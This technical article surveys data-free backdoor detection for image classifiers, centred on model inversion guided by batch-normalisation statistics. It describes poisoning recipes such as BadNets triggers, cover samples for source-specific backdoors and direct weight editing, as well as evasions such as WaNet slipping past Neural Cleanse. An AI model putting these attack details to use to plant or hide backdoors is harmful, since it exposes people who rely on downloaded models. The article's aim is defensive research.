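# Detecting backdoors without training data: model inversion guided by batch-normalisation statistics

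## Backdoors, trigger search and the missing clean data

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network so that it assigns any input containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. The network performs normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor. Many detectors for image classifiers search for the trigger using clean images, meaning trigger-free images of the same kind as the training set. Someone who has only downloaded the network may have none, but they can try to reconstruct substitutes from the network itself, which is called model inversion. Batch-normalisation layers, which are common in image networks, can help because they store the mean and variance of the activations that the training images produced. It is less clear whether images recovered this way from a possibly poisoned network are good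 enough to judge whether it has a backdoor.

### A white square on a traffic sign

An image classifier is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes the pixel values of an image $x$, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over a set of labelled images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

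*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a malicious trainer can exploit this procedure without changing the network's architecture. The trainer stamps a trigger on some training images, changes their labels to a target class, and trains as usual. The network then reaches the lowest loss by learning both the real task and the link between the trigger and the target class.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, provide an example that will serve throughout. Their classifier sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. The trigger is a white 4-by-4 square in the bottom right corner, about 1.6% of the image. The poison rate, which is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, was 10%. After training, the network put 97.40% of triggered test images into the target class; this percentage is the attack success rate. Its accuracy on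 clean test images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a network trained on clean data, and a buyer would have no reason to find that suspicious. In symbols, the attacker replaces an image $x$ by

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, the pattern $p$ holds the white pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Such triggers can also work on physical objects. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their poisoned network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

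In most of this literature, the attacker supplies the network, either as a contractor who trains it or as a stranger who uploads it to a repository. The attacker controls the training data, the training code and the final weights, and can add a backdoor without retraining. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that implants a backdoor in a 200-class network in 73.3 milliseconds by editing the weights directly. The defender receives the finished network and must decide whether to trust it without knowing the trigger, the target class, or whether a backdoor exists.

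### Kinds of trigger

The white square works on every class of sign. A source-specific backdoor is narrower. The square might turn stop signs into speed limits without affecting other signs. To get this effect, the attacker adds images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls cover samples. Very few cover samples are needed. In an experiment in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), mislabelled images from the source class made up 2% of the training data and cover samples another 0.1%. The network then sent 97% of triggered source-class images to the target, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger moves each class to a different one, for instance class $i$ to class $i+1$.

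Triggers also differ in form. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a faint cartoon $k$ over a whole face photograph $x$, computing $x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with a small blend ratio $\alpha$. They also pasted sunglasses onto faces. In that attack, 57 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 (about one in ten thousand) gave a success rate above 90%.

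*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warped trigger, which shifts an image's existing pixels along a smooth, fixed displacement field instead of adding a pattern. On the German traffic signs, it reached an attack success rate of 98.78%, and human inspectors trying to tell warped images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for the older triggers tested. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses input-specific triggers. It trains a generator to produce a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another.

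### The trigger search of Neural Cleanse

Suppose the defender of the traffic-sign network looks for the smallest change that makes it classify every sign as "speed limit 50". In a clean network this change should be large, since signs differ from one another in many pixels. If the network has a backdoor targeting that class, the trigger's sixteen white pixels are enough, so the smallest change can be no larger than the trigger. Attackers also have reasons to keep triggers small.

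Neural Cleanse turns this into a trigger search. For each class $c$ in turn, it looks for a mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x_i \in X}\Big[\,\ell\big(c,\ f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1\Big].$$

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) write the objective this way in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*. The first term is the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ with $c$ as the desired answer, so it is small when the model classifies the stamped images as $c$. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the image the candidate trigger covers. The mask may take any value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can follow gradients. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the stamped images as $c$.

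The result is one mask size $s_c$ per class. Wang and colleagues take the median of these sizes, and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that first median. The anomaly index of a class is

$$\frac{|s_c - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

A class with an index above 2 and an unusually small mask counts as a target class. In the main experiment, all six poisoned networks had an index above 3, and the six matching clean networks stayed below 2. On the traffic signs, the recovered mask was in the same corner as the true one and had size 14.71, compared with 16 for the true square.

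Neural Cleanse has known weaknesses. When the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, the target class's mask size no longer stood out from those of the other classes. A source-specific trigger fails on most of the images in $X$, so the search has to run on every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Even the ordinary search took 5.2 hours on a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes. Warping does not fit the mask-and-pattern form, and Nguyen and Tran report that their warped backdoor escapes Neural Cleanse if training includes randomly warped images with correct labels. With those images, the network learns the chosen warp rather than its pixel-level side effects.

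The clean images form the set $X$, often called the base set. The objective uses them in its first term, where the network classifies each $x_i$ with the candidate trigger stamped on it, and through $\lambda$, because the 99% success rate is measured over $X$. The formula does not use their true labels. The images also do not have to come from the training set. When Wang and colleagues repeated the detection with half of the test set as $X$, it separated poisoned networks from clean ones as before.

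The optimiser would return a mask whatever replaced $X$, even noise, but the mask sizes would be comparable only under conditions that Dong and colleagues set out. The true trigger must still send the substitute images to the target class, and few other small patterns should do the same. The images should also be spread evenly over the classes, because if the network already assigns most of them to class $c$, the search finds a tiny mask for $c$ whether or not $c$ is a target. Reconstructions used in place of clean images have to meet these conditions.

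### Why the clean images may be missing

In 2017, Gu and colleagues wrote that networks in online repositories typically come with training and validation data. But Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) note in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that companies often train on proprietary data, and that services such as TensorFlow Hub let users download networks without publishing the images used to train them. Fu and colleagues consider a platform that wants to screen each upload before distributing it. Uploaders often supply no validation data, and for some tasks, such as diagnosing a rare disease from images, substitutes are hard to collect because the data are private.

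Platforms with thousands of networks for unrelated tasks, and auditors outside the institution that holds the data, most need a way to detect backdoors without clean data. Someone buying a traffic-sign classifier needs it less, because they could photograph signs themselves and would want to do so anyway to test the classifier's accuracy.

### What "data-free" can mean

Authors use the term for quite different situations, partly because access to the network and access to images vary independently. Here it means using no images from the network's training distribution, and doesn't specify what else a method uses.

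In the weights-only setting, the defender has the complete network but no images. Fu and colleagues work under this restriction, as do Zhang, Bai and colleagues in *BARBIE*. DeepInspect, an early detector built on reconstructed inputs, did too. Yu and colleagues' definition explicitly excludes training images, test images and any similar-looking surrogates. Inversion guided by batch-normalisation statistics can also meet this standard, since the statistics come in the same file as the weights.

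A defender with only query access can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the weights or compute gradients. Dong and colleagues run the trigger search in this setting by trying random variations of the mask and pattern and moving towards those that lower the loss. They tested it with clean images and with synthetic ones, made by adjusting random images until the network assigned each to the intended class. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 97.5% with either kind of image. On the much larger ImageNet, it was 96.0% with clean images and 95.5% with synthetic ones. These results suggest that a base set does not always have to look realistic.

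Methods that only query the model often still need some data. The defender in *AEVA* (2021) sees only the predicted label but has 40 clean images for each class. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which recovers candidate triggers through queries, also assumes limited data.

Other methods use images from another distribution. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use distorted pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of images of everyday objects, and measure how much a small perturbation raises the suspect network's confidence in them. This increase tends to be larger in a poisoned network. The method's accuracy was 79.4% without clean training images and 90.7% with a small number of them. The defender also needs their own clean classifier to set the threshold.

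The remaining option is a pretrained generator, a network already trained on other images to turn random codes into pictures. Chen and colleagues use one and call their method "in-distribution-data-free", which is accurate but easy to misread, because the generator brings in a great deal of information about what natural images look like. A suitable generator may be easy to find for faces, but for the rare-disease classifier it could be as hard to find as the scans.

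### Detection, recovery and removal

Wang and colleagues separate three goals. Detection means deciding whether the network has a backdoor and, if so, which class it targets. Recovery means finding the trigger, and removal means changing the network until the trigger stops working. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. In a face-recognition network whose trigger was a large square, the recovered mask had size 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and lay in a different part of the image, yet the outlier test still flagged the right class. In a traffic-sign network with separate backdoors in more than eight classes, the search recovered the triggers, but the outlier test failed because too many of the masks were small.

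For removal, they fine-tuned each network on a sample of clean images, a fifth of which carried the recovered trigger along with their correct labels. On the traffic signs the attack success rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 96.51% to 92.91%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the attack success rate at 95.69%, so the recovered trigger was doing the work. Chen and colleagues write this family of repairs as a single problem over a labelled base set $B$:

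$$\min_\theta\ \max_\delta\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in B} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step finds the one pattern $\delta$ that causes the most errors across the base set, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ until that pattern no longer causes errors. Unlike the detection objective, this objective contains the correct labels $y_i$. The outer step also relies on the same images to preserve the network's ordinary accuracy while its weights change.

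Much of the evidence on reconstructed images comes from removal experiments of this kind, and it applies only partly to detection. Both tasks depend on a trigger search over the base set, so images that cause errors in the search affect both. But a removal experiment starts from a network that the experimenters poisoned themselves, and it measures attack success rate and clean accuracy after the repair. Because it includes no clean networks, it can't show how often the same images would cause false alarms in a detector.

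## Why plain model inversion fails in deep convolutional networks

Model inversion reverses training by keeping the weights fixed and optimising the pixels of an image until the network assigns it to a chosen class. Fredrikson and colleagues described this form of it in 2015 as a privacy attack. Their attacker has a face-recognition network and the name of someone in its training set, and wants to know what that person looks like. Starting from a blank or random image, the attacker changes the pixels step by step to raise the probability the network assigns to that name.

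The objective, as Chen and colleagues write it, is the ordinary training loss with the image as the unknown:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\ \ell\big(c, f(x)\big), \qquad \ell\big(c, f(x)\big) = -\log f_c(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the probability of the chosen class $c$. Gradient descent looks for a solution by repeating the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(c, f(x_t)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens, and $\eta$ is the step size. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient. The *Model Inversion* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, implements Fredrikson's algorithm with a default step size of 0.1, a stopping threshold of 0.99 and a limit of 10,000 steps.

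### Why it worked on shallow models

The simplest face recogniser has no hidden layers. It gives each class $k$ a score $s_k = w_k\cdot x + b_k$, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $f_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. For this model the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,\ell = -\Big(w_c - \sum_k f_k\,w_k\Big),$$

so each step adds the weights of class $c$ to the image and subtracts an average of all the classes' weights.

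Training builds those weights from the training images. Each update adds a small multiple of the image to $w_c$ if the image belongs to class $c$, and subtracts a small multiple if it doesn't. After training, $w_c$ is roughly a composite of one person's portraits minus everyone else's. If all the portraits are frontal and similarly framed, the eyes and mouths line up and the composite looks like a face.

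Small networks with a hidden layer or two can still behave this way. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, report that Fredrikson's attack works well on multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. They then tried it on a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The attack failed to produce clear digits, even though they gave it exact gradients where the original method had approximated them. They judged this by eye on ten classes, but digits are among the easiest images to reconstruct. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, however, counts only linear and logistic regression as earlier successes, with no convincing results even on simple neural networks.

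Hitaj and colleagues suggest that the network contains the relevant information, but that the gradient leads to a region of pixel space unlike the training data. This happens for several separate reasons.

### Two scores and a thousand pixels

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and takes 1,000 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. Its first score $s_1$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first 500 pixels, and $s_2$ is 0.1 times the sum of the other 500. A change $v$ to the image leaves both scores alone exactly when

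$$w_1\cdot v = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\cdot v = 0.$$

These are two equations in 1,000 unknowns, so the image can change in 998 independent directions without changing $s_1$ or $s_2$. The probabilities depend only on the difference $s_1 - s_2$, so 999 directions leave them unchanged. For example, brightening 250 pixels in each half of a plain grey image and darkening the other 250 by the same amount turns the picture into static but leaves the output exactly the same.

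Gradient descent does nothing about these directions. For class 1 the gradient of the loss is $-(1-f_1)(w_1-w_2)$, so every step moves the image along the single direction $w_1 - w_2$, and after any number of steps

$$x_T = x_0 + a\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

for some positive number $a$. If the starting image $x_0$ was noise, the noise is still there in the other 999 directions. A blank start avoids that, and gives an image with one bright half and one dark half. In a face recogniser the same calculation gives the composite portrait.

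Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that, although a deep network's scores are not linear in the pixels, each score is approximately linear near any given image, with its gradient as the weights. The traffic-sign classifier takes 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each) and returns 43 scores. At any image, there are therefore at least 3,029 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels leaves all the scores unchanged to a first approximation.

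Images that differ more widely can also produce nearly the same output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the 1,000 class scores that a photograph produced in a copy of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They then searched repeatedly from random noise for images with nearly the same scores, and found visibly different pictures. For a photograph of a flamingo, the reconstructions contained several birds or parts of birds, at different positions and sizes.

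### What a classifier has no reason to keep

The number of unused directions would matter less if the used ones described whole objects. A classifier's training gives it no reason to describe whole objects, as Bayes' rule makes plain:

$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

Here $p(x\mid c)$ is how likely the image $x$ is among images of class $c$, and the classifier learns to approximate $p(c\mid x)$. If an image is a billion times less likely than a real photograph under every class, that factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so a perfect classifier would assign the image to the same class as the photograph with the same confidence. A real classifier is even less reliable on such images because it wasn't trained on them.

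In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. Instead they produced what they named fooling images, which a network classifies with near-certainty but a person can't recognise. One of their methods, an evolutionary algorithm, mutated random images and kept the highest-scoring ones for each class. On a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce patterns resembling television static for all ten digits, each classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

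The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Mutating a program that draws regular patterns instead raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Following the gradient, as model inversion does, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Noise that an ImageNet classifier labels with high confidence is therefore easier to find by following the gradient than by blindly mutating pixels.

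The regular patterns give some idea of what the network had learned. The image it classified as a starfish had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one it classified as a baseball had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these networks tend to learn local features more than an object's overall arrangement.

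The features that separate classes may not belong to the object. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) reports that images of dumbbells generated from a network at Google had muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs always showed someone lifting. This is slightly worrying for poisoned networks, since a trigger is also a feature that accompanies a class label without being part of the object.

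*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) reports that a good deal of information about a particular photograph survives in AlexNet's deep layers and even in its predicted probabilities. But recovering it took a second network, trained on a large set of natural images to turn those values back into pictures. With simple hand-written constraints instead, reconstructions from the last layers did not look much like natural images.

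### The loss runs out before an object appears

Inversion might still reach a proper image if it kept going long enough. In the linear example, take a noise image with pixel values between 0.1 and 0.9 and with equal scores for the two classes. Brighten each of the first 500 pixels by 0.1 and darken each of the others by 0.1. The difference in scores rises by $1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10$, which gives

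$$f_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995, \qquad \ell \approx 0.00005.$$

The picture is the same static with a slight shift in brightness, yet the loss is almost zero. The gradient contains the factor $1 - f_1$, so it has shrunk too, and each step is now about 11,000 times smaller than at the start. The problem is worse for images with more pixels, because tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score.

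One remedy is to maximise the score $s_c$, which has no upper limit. Simonyan and colleagues do this for a related reason. When the target is the probability of a class, the optimiser can raise it simply by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and got less distinct pictures. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making images that excite chosen parts of a network, also found that raw scores gave better-looking results, but it leaves open whether this explanation is right or whether softmax is just hard to optimise through. A gradient that doesn't vanish helps only if following it makes the image look more like an object.

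### Gradients with a grid in them

In deep convolutional networks, the gradient also has an artificial texture. Many layers shrink the image by applying their filters only at every second position (a stride of two). *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this produces the texture when the gradient is computed backwards through the network.

A filter three pixels wide, moving along a row with a stride of two, covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall in one. In the backward pass, each window contributes to the gradient at every pixel it covers, so alternate pixels receive twice as many contributions. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many as others. The trained weights could compensate but seldom do so completely, and several such layers can compound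 the pattern at different scales.

Max pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient goes entirely to the pixel that held that value. Odena and colleagues believe this causes a less orderly kind of high-frequency noise. Since model inversion adds the gradient to the image at every step, both patterns build up in the reconstruction.

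The best evidence that the layers cause the grid is that the artefacts were severe when the network was applied at a fixed position and weaker when the position shifted at each step. *Feature Visualization* treats strided layers and pooling as an important part of the explanation, but notes that the cause of the patterns is not fully understood. Removing the grid would not fix inversion completely, because the linear classifier, which has no strided layers and a perfectly smooth gradient, still classifies static as the target class.

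### Free layers in the middle

A photograph of a stop sign produces characteristic activations throughout a network, from edges in the early layers to shapes and parts of the sign in later ones. Plain inversion checks only the final score, so an image can score highly even if its intermediate activations form combinations that no photograph would produce. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) identify this lack of constraint as a weakness of earlier methods.

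Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments suggest how much the middle layers could contribute. They inverted the activations of every layer of AlexNet, including the final scores. The first few layers determined the photograph almost completely. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers stayed faithful to it, though deeper layers gave blurrier images, and only the fully connected layers at the end gave a loose rearrangement of its parts. Matching the activations of an early layer therefore constrains an image far more tightly than matching the output. But these activations came from a known photograph, which the defender doesn't have.

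### Hand-made image priors

Without anything to match in the middle layers, researchers put constraints on the pixels. An image prior is a penalty that is small for images with some property natural pictures usually have. Mordvintsev and colleagues tried to turn noise into a banana and found that following the gradient alone worked poorly, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs, gave recognisable bananas. Their technique became known as DeepDream. Yin and colleagues write its objective as

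$$\min_x\ \ell\big(c, f(x)\big) + \alpha_{\mathrm{tv}}\,\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) + \alpha_{2}\,\mathcal{R}_{2}(x),$$

where the two $\alpha$ values set the strength of the penalties. In common forms, for a grey image, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{2}(x) = \sum_{i,j} x_{i,j}^2 .$$

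The pixel norm $\mathcal{R}_2$ measures how far the pixels are from their mean, which is taken to be zero. Simonyan and colleagues maximise $s_c - \lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$. If the score is linear with weights $w_c$, the maximum is at $x = w_c/(2\lambda)$. This solution contains none of the starting noise, because the penalty shrinks the image's components along every direction that the score does not depend on. The norm also stops pixels from growing without limit when the objective is a raw score. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the sixth power instead of the square, which has little effect on ordinary pixel values but penalises extreme ones heavily.

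Total variation, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{TV}}$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 32-by-32 image with $\beta = 2$, a faint checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1 has 1,984 neighbouring pairs and a penalty of $1984 \times 0.1^2 \approx 20$. A sharp vertical boundary between pure black and pure white, the kind that real objects have, has a penalty of 32. The penalty is very effective against the grid and the static, but it penalises faint noise almost as much as a strong edge.

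The exponent $\beta$ affects whether reconstructions have blurred edges or isolated spikes. With $\beta = 2$, spreading a step from black to white over ten pixels reduces its penalty to a tenth, so edges blur. With $\beta = 1$, gradual and sudden steps receive the same penalty, so edges can stay sharp, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that isolated spikes appeared in their reconstructions. They chose $\beta = 2$ and accepted a washed-out look. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) combines both kinds of penalty in a single objective that can be used to match a photograph's activations or to excite a chosen unit.

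DeepDream also shifts the image at random between steps, so the image has to raise the score at many offsets and can't rely on a pattern tied to one particular grid.

None of this includes information about what a stop sign looks like. A smoothness penalty rules out static, but a vast number of smooth images contain no object. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's final scores, they measured a conflict between matching the scores and keeping the image smooth. Under the weakest smoothness penalty, the reconstruction's scores differed from the photograph's by 5.3% of the typical distance between two photographs' scores. Under a penalty a hundred times stronger, the error rose to 8.5%, but they chose those images because they were easier to interpret. With a much weaker penalty, the reconstructions still matched the scores closely but barely resembled natural images. A better optimiser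 would not help, because the images that matched more closely looked worse. Yin and colleagues likewise found DeepDream's images so unlike real ones that they were of little use for training a second network.

### Training image, typical image or accepted input

The literature uses "inversion" for at least three outcomes, so whether an inversion has succeeded depends on its goal. The most demanding goal is to recover an actual training image. A less demanding one is to produce a typical image of the class, which looks as if it could have come from the training set. The least demanding is to find any input that the network assigns to the class, which fooling images already achieve.

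Fredrikson's attack on faces makes it hard to distinguish recovering an actual training image from generating a typical one, because each class is one person and a typical image is enough to identify them. Hitaj and colleagues illustrate this with a generated face that looks essentially like a photograph of their victim, "Alice", but was never in the training set. The pictures they generated for a class of about 6,000 horse photographs suggested that the class contained animals, probably horses, but did not reproduce any one photograph.

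A backdoor detector does not need the actual training images, since a trigger search can run on any images that meet Dong and colleagues' conditions. The defender chooses the class for each input, so the accepted inputs can be spread evenly over the classes.

The real trigger is less certain to work on these images, and many other small changes might work too. In the linear example, an inversion that stops at a probability of 0.99 leaves a difference in scores of only 4.6. Darkening each of the first 500 pixels by just under 0.05 and brightening the rest by the same amount cancels that difference for every such image. A trigger search over these images could find this kind of change even in a clean network. If the inversion instead pushes the scores much higher, the real trigger may be too weak to overturn them. A typical image is safer if its scores, and their response to small changes,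 resemble those of a real photograph, but its appearance doesn't guarantee this.

The reconstructions of a class also need to vary. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimisation generally gives one extreme example of whatever it maximises, whereas a class such as "dog" includes both close-ups of faces and whole animals seen from the side. If all the reconstructions are near-copies, a small change that works on one will probably work on all of them, and the search loses the benefit of a larger base set.

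Still, accepted inputs are sometimes enough, as Dong and colleagues' synthetic images were. In *TRIGS*, Hussein, Subramaniam Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) detect backdoors without searching for a trigger. For each class, they optimise one image to maximise the class score and another to minimise it, using total variation and pixel-norm penalties. A separate classifier then predicts from all these images whether the network has a backdoor. They reason that a trigger leaves traces in the images. For example, adding the trigger may be the easiest way to lower the score of a class other than the target. The images need only differ systematically between clean and poisoned networks, even if they don't look like members of their classes. However, to train the classifier, the defender needs networks already known to be clean or poisoned, and making them may require some clean data.

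Removing a backdoor requires better images than detecting one, because the repair also retrains the network on them. Retraining on static labelled "stop sign" does little to help the network keep recognising real stop signs. Chen and colleagues report unsatisfactory repairs with base sets made by plain inversion, the method DeepInspect used.

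## How batch-normalisation statistics guide the reconstruction

A defender without images cannot measure the activations that real photographs produce in the middle layers of a network. The means and variances stored in batch-normalisation layers, or BN statistics, summarise these activations, and the defender can reconstruct images whose activations match them.

### What a batch-normalisation layer stores

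Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling every channel during training, so that later layers would not have to keep adjusting to changes in the range of their inputs. Training processes images in small groups, or batches. For a batch of $m$ images and a channel with $p \times q$ positions, the layer takes all $n = mpq$ activations $a_i$ and computes

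$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\mu_B)^2.$$

It then outputs

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{a_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned weights, one pair per channel, which let the network undo the normalisation where that helps. With batch-normalisation layers, a higher learning rate and a few other changes, an ImageNet classifier needed 2.1 million training steps to match the accuracy that the original network reached in 31 million. According to Yin and colleagues, almost all high-performing convolutional networks had adopted batch normalisation by 2019.

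During training, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. A finished classifier should give the same answer for a traffic sign whatever else it processes at the same time, so it needs a fixed mean and variance for each channel. The layer therefore keeps running averages as training proceeds. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the update rule for the mean as

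$$\bar\mu \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\bar\mu + \rho\,\mu_B,$$

and the variance follows the same pattern. The momentum $\rho$ is a small number, often 0.1. A batch from $k$ updates ago then has weight $\rho(1-\rho)^k$, so the last 22 batches carry about 90% of the total. With 128 images per batch, the stored values mostly describe some 2,800 images as the nearly finished network processed them.

After training, the formula uses $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ instead of $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$. They change whenever images pass forward through the network in training mode, as *This dataset does not exist* (2019) explains, and are not set by gradient descent. The network needs them to classify a single image, so they come in the same file as the weights. However, because the rescaling is fixed after training, an engineer can merge it into the neighbouring convolution to save computation, and the merged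 network no longer contains a separate mean and variance.

### DeepInversion step by step

Yin and colleagues call their inversion method DeepInversion. It starts from a batch of noise images, with every pixel drawn from a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and assigns each image a class. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pass the whole batch through the network, keeping the weights and the BN statistics fixed.
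2. At each batch-normalisation layer $l$, compute the mean and variance of every channel over the batch, giving two lists of numbers, $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat x)$.
3. Add up the class loss, the image priors used in DeepDream, and the distance between these lists and the stored ones.
4. Change the pixels of all the images in the direction that lowers the total.

The objective is

$$\min_{\hat x}\ \ell\big(y, f(\hat x)\big) + \alpha_{\mathrm{tv}}\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat x) + \alpha_2\mathcal{R}_2(\hat x) + \alpha_{\mathrm f}\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{feature}}(\hat x),$$

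$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{feature}}(\hat x) = \sum_l \big\lVert \mu_l(\hat x)-\bar\mu_l\big\rVert_2 + \sum_l \big\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\bar\sigma_l^2\big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the whole batch and $y$ is the list of classes assigned to its images. The norm is the square root of the summed squared differences over a layer's channels. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used batches of 256 images and 2,000 updates, with a learning rate of 0.05. The weights were $\alpha_{\mathrm{tv}} = 2.5\times10^{-5}$ and $\alpha_2 = 3\times10^{-8}$, with $\alpha_{\mathrm f}$ between 1 and 100.

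The BN penalty discourages static. Suppose an early filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. If the pixels are independent noise with variance 1, the difference has variance $1+1=2$. If the training images are photographs with the same pixel variance and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, the stored variance is $2(1-0.9)=0.2$, so the variance of static is 1.8 too high. Penalising total variation would also remove the static, but that penalty is lowest for a blank image. The BN penalty also counts against a blank image, whose variance of 0 is 0.2 too low, so it favours reconstructions with about as much edge and texture as the training images.

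The penalty also keeps the optimisation going once the network is confident of the class. At that point the gradient in plain inversion almost vanishes, but DeepInversion continues to change the pixels as long as any layer's statistics differ from the stored values.

There are also many more constraints. He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, list 36 batch-normalisation layers in ResNet-34, a common convolutional network. These layers have 8,512 channels and 17,024 stored numbers in total, compared with ten class scores on CIFAR-10. Still, a batch of 256 small images contains 786,432 pixel values, or about 46 for every stored number, so many quite different batches could match the statistics equally well.

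### Training a student on reconstructions

Yin and colleagues tested the images through knowledge distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts from random weights $W_S$ and minimises

$$\min_{W_S}\ \sum_{\hat x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\hat x),\,p_S(\hat x)\big),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. The student trains only on reconstructions, and the experimenters then measure its accuracy on real images. If the reconstructions lack something that matters for recognising a cat, the student should have trouble with real cats.

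They also used the student to make the reconstructions more varied. Their adaptive variant adds a fourth penalty,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{compete}}(\hat x) = 1-\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_T,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_S,M)\Big), \qquad M=\tfrac12(p_T+p_S),$$

which is smallest when the teacher and student disagree. Since the class loss still requires the teacher to recognise each image, the optimiser looks for images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not yet. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive variant generated a new batch after every 50 steps of student training. For the ImageNet class "hand-held computer", later rounds produced images that included the hands holding the device.

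The table gives the students' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. Each row adds one penalty to the row above.

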